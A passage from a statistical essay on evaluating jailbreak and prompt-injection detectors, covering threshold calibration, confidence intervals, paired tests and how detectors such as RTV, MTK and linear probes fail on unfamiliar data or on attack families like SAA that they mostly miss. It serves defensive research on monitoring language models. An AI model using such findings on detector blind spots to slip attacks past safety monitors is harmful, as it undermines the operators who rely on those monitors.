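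| One-class SVM, Qwen3 8B | 0.885 ± 0.007 | 0.252 ± 0.026 |
| Supervised linear probe, LLaMA3 8B | 0.972 ± 0.003 | 0.905 ± 0.014 |

A Gaussian mixture models the safe data as several overlapping normal distributions, and a one-class SVM draws a boundary around that data. The standard deviation of the detection rate is four to ten times that of the AUROC.

Even with the data held constant, a small change in the score can change the detection rate much more than the AUROC. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) fitted linear probes for harmful intent on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. One method took the difference between the class means, as RTV does for its refusal direction, and the other adjusted that direction to improve a smooth version of AUROC. The two directions were only 9 degrees apart on average. Over twelve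 small language models, the mean AUROC was 0.975 for the first method and 0.982 for the second, but the mean detection rates at 1% FPR were 70.6% and 79.7%. Redrawing the fitting data also rotates the direction, so the AUROC could have an SD of a few thousandths across splits while the detection rate has an SD of several percentage points.

### Thresholds read off the test set

Llorente-Saguer read those detection rates off the test set's ROC curve at an FPR of 1%. The test set has 750 harmless prompts, and 1% of that is 7.5, so the point lies between the seventh and eighth false alarms. It meets the target FPR by construction, as do the thresholds of Feng and colleagues, but an operator's threshold may miss it.

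A threshold read off the test set also has sampling error, and the second term of the variance formula then contains the number of harmless test examples in place of m. A repeated-split test cannot detect this error because all the splits share the same test set. Each detector's threshold comes from the same test prompts, so the realized FPR is identical every time and the split SD includes only the changes in the score. With thresholds from calibration data, the realized FPR varies from split to split, and the detection rate varies with it.

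In their experiment on calibration size, Derya and Sunar set RTV's threshold to give a 5% FPR on the 100 harmless and 100 harmful test prompts combined, and the false positives fit that description:

| Calibration prompts per class | Harmless flagged (of 100) | Harmful flagged (of 100) | Both (of 200) | Attack prompts detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 79.3% |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 100% |
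| 30 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 97.0% |
| 50 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 100% |
| 100 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 100% |

Every row has exactly ten false positives. If the thresholds had been set from calibration scores, the number of false positives would typically have differed from ten by about four with 100 prompts per class, and by more with fewer prompts.

The detection rates therefore measure how well the score separates the groups at each calibration size, but not how hard it is to find the threshold. Finding it is hardest in the top rows. With ten prompts per class, an operator has 20 scores for setting a 5% threshold, so the threshold is the highest score. Even if these prompts had not been used to fit the score, the true FPR could be anywhere from 0.1% to 17%. The paper's advice that 20 prompts per class are enough for a detection rate of at least 97% applies to an operator who already knows the right threshold. Forty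 threshold examples are too few to guarantee an FPR of at most 5% with 95% confidence.

Pooling the two classes hides a difference in their false-alarm rates. With 100 calibration prompts per class, RTV flagged 7 of the 100 harmless prompts and 3 of the 100 plainly harmful ones. An operator whose traffic is almost all harmless should expect a false-alarm rate nearer 7% than the pooled 5%, although the exact 95% confidence interval for 7 out of 100 is wide, from 2.9% to 13.9%.

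RTV detected 99.9% ± 0.2% of attack prompts in Derya and Sunar's five-split test, but they did not publish the realized FPRs. Those would probably show whether the thresholds came from the test set here too, since all five FPRs would then be 5%. The source of the thresholds makes little difference to the detection rate at this operating point. Nearly every attack prompt already scores above the threshold, so RTV's ROC curve is almost flat at an FPR of 5% and the threshold term is close to zero.

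The threshold matters much more at an FPR of 1%, where RTV's detection rate was 81.1%. Between 1% and 5% the curve rises by 18.9 points, an average slope of 4.7. With that slope and m = 200, the variance formula gives a spread of 3.3 points from the threshold and 3.1 from the attack prompts, or 4.5 combined. This is probably an underestimate, because ROC curves tend to be steepest at the lowest FPRs. So an operator who set a 1% threshold on 200 prompts could expect a spread more than ten times the published ± 0.2 points, even if redrawing the calibration set had no effect on the score.

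### Limits on a detection rate of 100%

The variance formula breaks down when a detector catches everything. With 164 of 164 attack prompts detected, TPR(1 − TPR)/n₊ is zero, and so is a bootstrap estimate. The binomial distribution still gives a useful limit. If the true detection rate is p, the probability of catching 164 independent prompts in a row is p¹⁶⁴. The lower end of the exact 95% interval is the value of p for which this probability is 2.5%:

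p = 0.025^(1/164) = 0.978

The 164 detections are therefore compatible with a true rate of 97.8%, at which one attack in 45 gets through. (The limit is 97.8% because a two-sided interval leaves 2.5% at each end. A one-sided 95% limit would be 98.2%.) The same method works for the other results:

| Attack prompts detected (of 164) | Detection rate | Exact 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 164 | 100% | 97.8% to 100% |
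| 163 | 99.4% | 96.6% to 99.98% |
| 159 | 97.0% | 93.0% to 99.0% |
| 133 | 81.1% | 74.2% to 86.8% |
| 130 | 79.3% | 72.2% to 85.2% |

RTV's small split SD does not show that its true detection rate is at least 99.5%, because 164 attack prompts are too few to support that claim, however many splits a researcher runs on them. To raise the lower limit to 99%, a detector would have to catch 368 attack prompts without a miss.

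These intervals also assume that the prompts are independent. Derya and Sunar collected their 164 attack prompts from several configurations of one attack, so some may be versions of the same request. If the prompts formed 82 pairs and the detector always caught or missed both prompts in a pair, the lower limit for a perfect score would be 95.6%.

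## Judging a small difference between two detectors

Derya and Sunar recommend running RTV on three layers, but in their own tests a two-layer version had a slightly higher AUROC. They compared six sets of layers, with five cosines per layer:

| Layers | Features | Covariance entries per class | AUROC | Attack prompts detected at 5% FPR (of 164) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 | 5 | 15 | 0.9924 | 160 |
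| 25 | 5 | 15 | 0.9463 | 113 |
| 32 | 5 | 15 | 0.9874 | 156 |
| 18, 32 | 10 | 55 | 0.9964 | 163 |
| 18, 25, 32 | 15 | 120 | 0.9946 | 164 |
| 18, 22, 25, 29, 32 | 25 | 325 | 0.9962 | 164 |

Adding layer 25 to layers 18 and 32 lowered the AUROC by 0.0018, which Derya and Sunar call "likely due to increased covariance estimation noise". That is plausible, because the larger covariance matrix has to be estimated from the same 100 prompts per class. But adding layers 22 and 29 as well brought the AUROC back up to 0.9962, even though the five-layer version has almost three times as many entries to estimate as the three-layer one. Those two layers may have added enough information to outweigh the extra noise. The drop may also be due to chance, since it amounts to only 59 of the 32,800 pairs of attack and ordinary prompts and might disappear or reverse on another test set.

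### Error bars and shared examples

Checking whether the error bars of the two versions overlap, as many readers would, is too strict a test of whether they differ. With a test-set standard error of 0.0041 for each AUROC, the 95% intervals extend 0.008 either way, so they overlap unless the AUROCs differ by at least 0.016. But a gap of 0.0114 would be significant at the 5% level even if the two versions had been tested on separate prompts, because the standard error of their difference would be √2 × 0.0041, or 0.0058.

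Both versions were in fact tested on the same prompts, and they share two layers. A prompt that one version ranks badly will usually give the other trouble too, so their errors partly cancel in the difference. The variance of a difference has a term for this:

Var(A − B) = SE²(A) + SE²(B) − 2ρ · SE(A) · SE(B)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two AUROCs over repeated test sets. If both standard errors are 0.0041, the result depends only on ρ:

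| Correlation ρ | Standard error of the difference | 0.0018 in standard errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0058 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.0041 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 0.0026 | 0.69 |
| 0.95 | 0.0013 | 1.39 |

Derya and Sunar don't publish the scores, so the correlation ρ is unknown. If ρ is 0.8, a reasonable guess for two versions this similar, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.0033 to +0.0069, so either version could be better. The gap would be significant only if ρ were about 0.975 or higher. The standard errors are also guesses, and the Hanley–McNeil figure may be twice the true one for RTV. If both standard errors are halved and ρ is 0.8, the gap is 1.4 standard errors, still below the 1.96 needed for significance.

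A gap of 0.0018 would be on the edge of significance with about eight times as many test examples, or 1,312 attack prompts and 1,600 ordinary ones. But if the true difference is exactly 0.0018, the measured difference would still fall short of significance half the time. An 80% chance of a significant result would require a test set about sixteen times as large as the original.

The split SD is no better as a yardstick. The gap of 0.0018 is smaller than RTV's split SD of 0.003, and it is tempting to conclude that the choice of calibration set could have produced it. Whether it could depends on whether the two versions rise and fall together. Here are invented AUROCs for two versions fitted on the same five splits:

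| Split | Two layers | Three layers | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9925 | 0.9905 | 0.0020 |
| 2 | 0.9950 | 0.9933 | 0.0017 |
| 3 | 0.9964 | 0.9947 | 0.0017 |
| 4 | 0.9985 | 0.9967 | 0.0018 |
| 5 | 0.9996 | 0.9978 | 0.0018 |
| Mean | 0.9964 | 0.9946 | 0.0018 |
| SD | 0.0028 | 0.0029 | 0.0001 |

Each version's score varies by about 0.003 across splits, but the two-layer version scores higher on every split by nearly the same margin. If each version had been fitted on its own five splits, the standard error of the difference from calibration alone would be √2 × 0.003/√5, or 0.0019, and the same gap would be weak evidence of a real difference. A researcher who compares two detectors should therefore fit both on the same splits and save the result for each split, because published summaries such as "0.996 ± 0.003" and "0.995 ± 0.003" don't contain enough information to compare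 them.

### DeLong's paired test

With the test scores in hand, nobody has to guess ρ. DeLong and colleagues designed their method for comparing detectors on the same examples. The researcher calculates the shares V and W, as for a single AUROC, under both detectors, and takes the differences ΔVᵢ for each harmful example and ΔWⱼ for each harmless one. Both sets of differences average to D, the difference in AUROC, and

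SE²(D) = Σᵢ (ΔVᵢ − D)² / [n₊(n₊ − 1)] + Σⱼ (ΔWⱼ − D)² / [n₋(n₋ − 1)]

In large samples, D/SE(D) follows a standard normal distribution if the two detectors rank equally well.

Take the test set with harmful scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and harmless scores of 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a second detector that gives the second harmful example 0.5 instead of 0.7. The AUROCs are 11/12 and 10/12, so D is 1/12, or 0.083. Only one harmful example changed its V, by 1/4, and only one harmless example changed its W, by 1/3. The two terms of the formula are each 0.0069, and the standard error is 0.12. Treating the detectors as if they had been tested on separate examples would give 0.22. The correlation implied by these figures is 0.79. (Seven examples are far too few for the normal approximation, so the numbers only illustrate the arithmetic.)

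Detection rates need a paired comparison too, and when one detector misses nothing it is very short. The three-layer version of RTV caught all 164 attack prompts, so every prompt that another version missed is a disagreement in favour of three layers. The exact form of McNemar's test treats each disagreement as a coin toss. If m disagreements all go the same way, the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)ᵐ, or 1 if there is only one disagreement:

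| Compared with three layers | Extra misses | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layers 18 and 32 | 1 | 1 |
| Layer 18 alone | 4 | 0.125 |
| Layer 32 alone | 8 | 0.008 |

Significance at the 5% level requires at least six disagreements in the same direction. The data therefore support using three layers over layer 32 alone, but do not clearly support using them over layer 18 alone. The p-value of 0.008 is too low if some of the eight missed prompts are versions of one request.

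Larger differences between RTV versions do exceed sampling error. With three layers, Derya and Sunar got an AUROC of 0.9761 from the last token alone and 0.9946 from the last five. The Hanley–McNeil formula gives a standard error of 0.0086 for the lower figure. With ρ at 0.8, the difference of 0.0185 has a standard error of 0.0058, so it is about 3.2 standard errors from zero. Going from three tokens to five added only 0.0029, and that difference is as uncertain as the one in the layer comparison.

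### Resampling splits and test examples together

DeLong's test compares two finished detectors. An operator who will calibrate a detector afresh wants to compare the two recipes, which means allowing for new calibration sets as well as new prompts. *The MultiBERTs* (2021), a study of retrained copies of the language model BERT, describes a suitable bootstrap. The method resamples the training seeds and the test examples separately, and for a paired comparison it uses the same resamples for both models. Calibration splits can take the place of seeds:

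1. Save the scores of both detectors on every test example under each of the K splits.
2. Draw K splits with replacement.
3. Draw n₊ harmful and n₋ harmless test examples with replacement.
4. For each drawn split, calculate both AUROCs on the drawn examples and subtract one from the other.
5. Average the K differences.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a few thousand times, and take the middle 95% of the averages as the interval.

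For each test example drawn, the researcher uses its scores from both detectors, which preserves the correlation between them. If the two detectors were fitted on different splits, the researcher draws splits independently for each detector but uses the same test examples for both, then compares the two average AUROCs. The procedure also works for detection rates, because the researcher can apply each split's own thresholds.

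Five splits are a weak basis for step 2. Resampling five values gives a variance that is on average a fifth too small, for the same reason that the ordinary SD divides by K − 1. The bootstrap also can't correct for the overlap between splits drawn from a small pool. Neither problem would matter much for the invented figures above, since nearly all the uncertainty comes from the test prompts.

If the detectors have no calibration step to repeat, a paired bootstrap over test examples is enough. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) uses one to compare the AUROCs of automated graders that decide whether a jailbreak succeeded. On 262 responses labelled by people, the paper's own grader was right 91.6% of the time and an earlier one, StrongREJECT, was right 92.0% of the time, a net difference of one response. StrongREJECT missed no successful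 jailbreaks, whereas the new grader missed about three but made up for most of them with fewer false alarms. The accuracy figures alone don't show these disagreements, but a paired bootstrap accounts for them by keeping both graders' verdicts on each response together when it resamples.

### What a t-test across splits answers

A researcher with K paired differences may be inclined to run a t-test on them:

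t = d̄ / (s/√K)

where d̄ is the mean difference and s is the standard deviation of the differences. For the five invented splits, t is about 33 and the p-value is about 0.000005. The same gap of 0.0018 was only 0.69 standard errors from zero when the test prompts were allowed to vary.

Both calculations are correct, but they concern different populations. The t-test treats the splits as the sample and the 364 test prompts as given. It shows that on these prompts the two-layer recipe beats the three-layer one for almost any calibration set from the same pool. The test set may still happen to favour two layers. In terms of the four parts of a measured AUROC, the difference on split k is

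dₖ = δ + t′ + eₖ

where δ is the true difference between the recipes, t′ is the advantage that this test set gives to one of them, and eₖ is everything that changes from split to split. Averaging over splits removes eₖ and leaves δ + t′. Two different recipes will hardly ever have a δ + t′ of exactly zero, so with enough splits the t-test will find a significant difference between almost any two detectors.

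A few hundred calibration splits can make a very small difference in AUROC statistically significant. Suppose one recipe is better by 0.0002 on a fixed test set, and the paired differences have an SD of 0.002. On RTV's test set, 0.0002 amounts to six or seven misordered pairs out of 32,800, yet about 384 splits would make the difference significant. Refitting RTV on stored activations takes little enough compute that anyone could run that many splits in an afternoon. Reports should therefore give the number of splits alongside any p-value from a fixed test set, but the size of the difference is more useful than either.

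### When training and test data come from one pool

A t-test has a different fault when researchers redraw the test set along with the training set. The test set then varies, but the results are correlated because the splits reuse the same examples. Afendras and Markatou (2015), in *Optimality of Training/Test Size and Resampling Effectiveness of Cross-Validation Estimators*, write the variance of an average over K random splits as

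Var = (V − C)/K + C

V is the variance of the result from one split, and C is the covariance between the results from two splits. As the number of splits grows, the variance of the mean result falls toward C. The ordinary t-test assumes that C is zero.

No one can estimate C directly from one pool, because that would take several independent pools. Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, get round this by assuming that the correlation C/V equals the share of the data used for testing, n_test/(n_test + n_train). The sample variance S² of the K results estimates V − C. Putting the two together gives

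Var ≈ (1/K + n_test/n_train) · S²

The ordinary formula for the variance uses only 1/K, where K is the number of splits, while the corrected formula adds the ratio of test-set size to training-set size. With five splits and a test set half the size of the training set, this raises the multiplier from 0.2 to 0.7, so the standard error grows by a factor of √3.5, or 1.87. A difference that is three standard errors from zero under the ordinary formula is only 1.6 from zero under the corrected one. Adding splits shrinks only the 1/K term, so the corrected standard error has a floor. With the same size ratio, going from five splits to an unlimited number lowers it by only about 15%.

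The assumed correlation is a rule of thumb, justified mainly because it works tolerably well. *Inference for the Generalization Error* reports simulations in which tests based on the new variance estimates, unlike other tests then available, did not tend to find too many differences, and still had good power to find real ones. Nadeau and Bengio criticised most of the older tests for ignoring the choice of training set.

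The correction doesn't fit the fixed-test design, although it is easy to apply there by mistake. It scales up S², which doesn't include t′ when the test set is fixed, because t′ is then the same in every split. RTV has 364 test and 200 calibration prompts, so for the invented splits the correction would raise the standard error from 0.00005 to 0.00017. The test-set error is 0.0026, which is still fifteen times larger. Adding test prompts makes the comparison more precise, but the correction would increase the standard error because n_test/n_train gets larger. With a fixed test set, the two-way bootstrap is the better choice.

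### Twenty splits against one

*Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026) repeats its own comparison and shows how unreliable the result from one split can be. Its defect detector, like Deng's, scores a photograph by its distance from a memory bank of defect-free parts. An inspector corrects the detector's mistakes one at a time, and each correction changes the bank. The researchers wanted to know whether the inspector should review mistakes in random order or start with those closest to the threshold.

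In an early analysis with a single random seed, random order won on 9 of 11 product categories. A later analysis tested both orders on 15 categories with 20 splits each. Each split divided a category's test photographs 70/30 into a pool for corrections and a held-out set. The winner often changed from one split to another, and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test comparing the two orders split by split showed no significant difference in final AUROC on any category. The earlier finding was retracted.

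The held-out sets were small enough to explain this. For toothbrushes, each split held out about 13 photographs, apparently 4 of sound brushes and 9 of defective ones. These form 36 pairs of one sound and one defective brush, so AUROC can only move in steps of 1/36, or about 0.028. Over the 20 splits, the corrections changed AUROC by between −0.03 and +0.31, and the worst result amounts to ranking one more pair incorrectly.

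Testing 15 categories also raises the risk of a false positive. If no category had a real difference and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 54%. Abbas and colleagues use Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 15, the next smallest by 14, and so on. A comparison of two jailbreak detectors on twelve attack families needs the same correction, since the chance of a false positive would be 46% under the same assumptions.

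The 20 splits overlap, but Wilcoxon's test assumes they are independent. With 20 splits and a ratio of 30 to 70, Nadeau and Bengio's correction would make the standard error of a mean about 3.1 times as large. The correction doesn't apply directly to a rank test, but it suggests that the p-values are too small. The finding that review order makes no difference to the final AUROC still holds, since larger errors can only make a difference less significant. The claim that corrections help at all on screws is less certain. The AUROC for screws rose on 15 of 20 splits, with a corrected p-value of 0.032.

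### Choosing the best seed

A comparison can also go wrong before any test, if one detector gets more attempts than the other. The best of K equally good runs looks better than the average run by an amount that depends on K. For normally distributed results, it is 0.56 SDs for the better of two, 1.16 for the best of five and 2.25 for the best of fifty. With a split SD of 0.003, keeping the better of two calibration sets raises the AUROC by 0.0017 on average, almost exactly the gap between two and three layers of RTV. (There is no indication that Derya and Sunar chose among calibration sets.)

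MTK's published seeds show why readers should ask how seeds were chosen. They ranked first of 50 on three language models and second on the fourth. If the seeds had been picked without regard to performance, and the four models were independent, results at least that good would occur about one time in a million. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the rankings don't reveal the actual cause. The developers may have kept the best of several runs, or they may have adjusted other settings while using those seeds and ended up with settings that worked especially well with them. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting results over several reference draws.

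A detector run once, at an arbitrary seed, is at a disadvantage against one whose result was selected from several seeds. Giving both detectors the same number of runs and choosing among each detector's runs on validation data, as Kramár and colleagues did for their Gemini probes, removes this disadvantage. The test result then describes the whole procedure, including the search over seeds.

### Few correct answers and wide intervals

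With very small samples, researchers are more likely to overstate how similar two detectors are. Mittal and Mittal (2026), in *Does the Ranking Hold?*, compared four detectors of hallucinations, which are false answers that a language model presents as true. They asked two small models 200 trivia questions each. Llama-3.2-3B got 12 right and Qwen2.5-3B got 5. Each AUROC measures how well a detector separates those few correct answers from the wrong ones:

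| Detector | Llama-3.2-3B, AUROC (95% interval) | Qwen2.5-3B, AUROC (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token margin | 0.718 (0.573–0.838) | 0.887 (0.815–0.946) |
| Word overlap | 0.836 (0.746–0.908) | 0.873 (0.767–0.965) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.691 (0.499–0.859) | 0.892 (0.798–0.964) |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.723 (0.543–0.883) | 0.856 (0.720–0.960) |

Token margin uses the model's confidence in its words. The other three have the model answer again several times and measure how much the answers agree, based on shared words, meaning, or contradictions.

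The intervals within each column overlap, and Mittal and Mittal conclude that the word-overlap method is "statistically tied" with the two methods that need more computation. But all four detectors scored the same answers, so the comparison should be paired. On Llama, word overlap leads semantic entropy by 0.145, and the widths of the two intervals imply standard errors of about 0.041 and 0.092. If the detectors' errors are uncorrelated, the lead is 1.4 standard errors. The lead becomes significant once the correlation exceeds about 0.6, and at a correlation of 0.8 it is 2.3 standard errors. Correlations that high are possible because both methods look for agreement among repeated answers. Mittal and Mittal say they release the scores for each question, so a reader could run the paired test.

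If that test also found no significant difference, that would not show that the detectors perform equally well. At a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval for word overlap's lead over semantic entropy runs from −0.01 to +0.30. Word overlap could be slightly worse or much better, and 12 correct answers are too few to tell which.

The same caution applies to the paper's main finding, that the ranking of detectors reverses from one model to the other. The rank correlation is −0.80, but it comes from only four detectors. Of the 24 possible orders of four items, 4 give a correlation of −0.80 or lower, so two unrelated rankings would be this opposed one time in six. On Qwen, the best and worst detectors differ by 0.036 in AUROC. Each of the five correct answers carries a fifth of the weight in the AUROC, so moving one from the right end of a detector's scores to the wrong end would change the AUROC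 by 0.2.

### Differences large enough to matter

Statistical significance depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the difference, so a smaller difference can be significant when a larger one is not. Abbas and colleagues added a filter to their correction method that lets only unfamiliar features into the memory bank. The filter lowered the final AUROC by 0.009 for metal nuts and by 0.044 for toothbrushes. The toothbrush loss is the greater concern for a factory that cares about accuracy, but only the metal nut loss was statistically significant, because the toothbrush results varied much more from split to split.

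It helps to decide before the test how large a difference would change the choice of detector. For RTV's two and three layers, the interval for the difference ran from −0.0033 to +0.0069, given a correlation of 0.8. An operator who would switch versions only for a gain of 0.01 can treat them as equivalent, because the whole interval lies within that margin. If a gain of 0.002 would matter, the result is inconclusive and more test prompts are needed. Choosing wrongly would matter little in this case, because both versions read activations that the model computes anyway.

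The margin should be in a unit the operator cares about, and AUROC often isn't. Abbas and colleagues found that on metal nuts both review orders ended at the same AUROC, but starting with the mistakes closest to the threshold reached it after an average of 4 reviews instead of 9. That difference matters to an inspector, but comparing only the final AUROCs doesn't show it.

The difference between two jailbreak detectors is usually best measured in attacks caught and false alarms raised at the chosen operating point. On Llama-3, the linear probe of Tehabsim and colleagues had a lower mean AUROC than MTK (0.938 against 0.962) and a lower average detection rate at a target FPR of 5% (68% against 74%). At a target of 1%, the probe caught 42% of attacks and MTK caught 17%, while the probe raised two false alarms on 500 harmless prompts and MTK raised three. These figures come from one reference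 bank and one set of thresholds, so the exact gap is uncertain. Still, an operator who could tolerate only 1% false alarms would have reason to prefer the probe, despite its lower AUROC.

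## What random splits cannot show about new data

Random calibration splits from one pool contain prompts from the same collections, with the same labels and the same flaws. The fixed test set usually comes from those collections too. If one detector built from the pool does worse on an operator's real traffic by some amount b, the others will probably do worse by about as much. The AUROC of detector k on the new data is then roughly

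aₖ(new) = aₖ − b

Subtracting the same b from all K values lowers the mean but leaves the split SD unchanged. The test-set effect t also cancels from the differences between splits. A larger test set from the same collections reduces t but not b. A split SD of 0.003 is therefore compatible with a b of 0.01 or 0.1. Measuring b requires data that differ from the pool in a known way.

### Harmless prompts from another source

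Harmless traffic is often the first thing to differ in new data. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% FPR on 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions, then counted false alarms on 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which real users wrote. They tested five detectors on four language models. Besides MTK and the linear probe, these were GradSafe, which compares a prompt's gradients with those of reference prompts; HiddenDetect, which reads hidden states; and windowed perplexity, which measures how improbable a prompt's wording is.

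| Realized FPR on ToxicChat | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

By chance alone, the false-alarm rate would seldom exceed about 9%, but 16 of the 20 rates do. On WildChat, another collection of real users' prompts, 19 of the 20 detector–model pairs exceeded the 5% target. HiddenDetect on Llama-3 exceeded it by a single false alarm, at 5.2%, but the linear probe's rates ranged from 15.2% to 25.6%.

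Redrawing the 200 Dolly prompts would not have revealed the problem. MTK and the linear probe give Dolly prompts lower scores than real users' prompts, so every draw would have produced a threshold too low for real users. One reason may be that 300 of the 800 harmless prompts used to fit these two detectors also came from Dolly. That can't be the whole explanation, because the false-alarm rate also rose for windowed perplexity, which has no such fitting data.

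The small number of examples used to set the threshold did not explain the high FPR either. When Tehabsim and colleagues recalibrated MTK on ToxicChat samples as small as the Dolly sample, the realized FPR stayed below that of the Dolly threshold. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference.

An operator can detect this failure with a calibration-transfer test, which keeps the threshold fixed, scores a sample of harmless prompts from the traffic the detector will screen, and counts the false alarms. A small sample is enough to detect a large failure. If the threshold was set on 200 examples with a 5% false-alarm target, 100 more prompts from the same source would produce more than ten false alarms only about 3% of the time. By contrast, MTK on Llama-2 would flag about 24 of 100 harmless ToxicChat prompts.

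Correcting the threshold lowers the detection rate. On Llama-2, MTK caught an average of 96.5% of attacks across the twelve jailbreak families with the Dolly threshold and 57.0% with one set on ToxicChat. On Llama-3, the average fell from 93.3% to 74.2%. Thresholds set on one group of real users transferred to the other group better than the Dolly thresholds did, but not perfectly, so an operator with a different kind of user still needs its own sample.

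### Reference examples of another kind

Changing the kinds of examples in the fitting data can have effects that random redraws never produce. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 1,600 prompts in MTK's reference bank with harmful prompts in the format of SAA, a jailbreak family that MTK mostly missed on three of the four models. None of the new prompts appeared in the test set. As a control, they replaced the same 200 prompts with ordinary harmful prompts from the same collection as the originals. After each replacement, they refitted the isolation forest and reset the threshold for a 5% FPR.

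The table gives the detection rate for SAA, followed by the mean for the other eleven families. Each figure is an average over three banks.

| Replacement | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.0% / 61.0% | 0.2% / 78.5% | 43.8% / 47.2% | 1.1% / 56.3% |
| Ordinary harmful prompts | 0.0% / 55.5% | 0.2% / 78.9% | 35.7% / 41.7% | 0.9% / 55.9% |
| SAA-format prompts | 70.6% / 56.4% | 100% / 72.7% | 32.4% / 9.5% | 100% / 49.2% |

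On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while mean detection of the other families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. The control replacement changed neither figure by more than half a point, so both changes came from the kind of prompt added. On Llama-2, detection of the other families fell by about five points, but it fell just as much in the control, so there is no sign that the SAA prompts themselves caused the drop.

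The Mistral results show most clearly why the experiment needed a control. The SAA prompts lowered detection of SAA from 43.8% to 32.4%, but ordinary prompts also lowered it, to 35.7%. Redrawing the bank can move this rate anywhere from 0% to 100%, so an average over three banks can't establish that the remaining difference is real. The loss for the other eleven families is much harder to dismiss, since their mean detection rate fell to 41.7% in the control and to 9.5% with the SAA prompts. Two variants of the inserted prompts gave 12.0% and 13.8%.

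Random draws from the original pool would contain few or no SAA-format prompts, so no number of splits could have shown these effects. A planned replacement can show them if the researcher includes a control of the same size and reports every attack family separately. An operator who adds examples of a new attack to the bank is making this kind of change, and should retest the attacks that the detector used to catch.

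### Datasets the detector has never seen

New attacks rarely come from the collections a developer used. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measures how much worse a detector performs on an unfamiliar source. Fomin assembled 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, including jailbreaks, prompt injections, plainly harmful requests and harmless text such as emails. Two datasets had the same set-up, so Fomin merged them, leaving 17.

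In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the researcher trains a detector on all datasets but one and tests it on the one left out:

resultᵢ = metric(detector trained on all D except Dᵢ, tested on Dᵢ)

Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains a detector on all the datasets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. With linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B, it gave an AUROC of 0.912, 8.4 points lower than the 0.996 from ordinary five-fold cross-validation, which mixes all the datasets before splitting them. The share of positive-negative pairs ranked in the wrong order was thus 8.8% instead of 0.4%. Across four language models, the AUROC gap ranged from 8 to 17 points.

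The sampling error usually estimated from a test set does not reveal a gap this large. Because there are so many prompts, DeLong's method gives a narrow 95% interval for the lower figure, from 0.911 to 0.915. The interval around the cross-validated 0.996 would be narrower still, and 0.912 would fall far below it.

Some of the gap may come from how the AUROC combines the datasets. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only harmful or only harmless prompts, so they have no AUROC of their own, and Fomin pooled the scores of all 17 probes. If one probe tends to give higher scores than another, the harmless prompts it scores can outrank harmful prompts scored by the other. Fomin notes that the best threshold varied widely between probes, which suggests that their scores were not quite on the same scale.

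Accuracy at a fixed threshold doesn't depend on comparing scores from different probes, and it also fell. Six of the datasets have official test sets, on which Fomin could measure accuracy after training on the same dataset:

| Dataset | Trained on the same dataset | Dataset left out of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
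| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset. Deepset's official test set has only 116 prompts, so its gap may be due to chance. The other gaps are too large to be chance, although Safeguard's is only 1.2 points. Enron contains only harmless emails, so its results are false-alarm rates: 0.8% when the probe had trained on such emails and 17.4% when it had not.

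Across all 17 held-out datasets, accuracy averaged 80.6%, with a standard deviation of 16.4 points and a range from 42.8% on HarmBench to 99.6% on Dolly. For estimating performance on a new source, the sample is the 17 datasets rather than the 105,000 prompts, so the standard error of the average is about 4 points. Even that figure assumes the datasets are a random sample of the sources an operator might meet. The results also depended on the language model. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks in the InjecAgent dataset, while probes on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

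A probe can do well in cross-validation by recognizing where a prompt came from. Fomin trained a classifier to name a prompt's dataset from the same Llama activations, and it was right 89.1% of the time. Eleven of the datasets have only one class, so for those the dataset determines the label.

It is less clear how much of the gap this explains. Fomin used a version of the probe with more interpretable features and found that 14 of the 50 most important features depended on particular datasets being in the training data. Removing those 14 changed the pooled AUROC by only 0.1 points because other features made up for them. Fomin does not claim that such shortcuts cause the gap. Accuracy on five datasets that contain both classes also dropped by a weighted average of 12.5 points.

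Leave-one-dataset-out testing can still overestimate how well a detector will perform on new data, because the dataset left out may resemble the others and none of the datasets contains attacks designed to evade the detector. The test also needs several datasets in each class. RTV's calibration pool has one harmless source (Alpaca) and one harmful source (HarmBench), so leaving either out would remove a whole class. The nearest substitute is to keep the same calibration data and test on harmless and harmful prompts from other collections.

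### Spread across seeds on unfamiliar data

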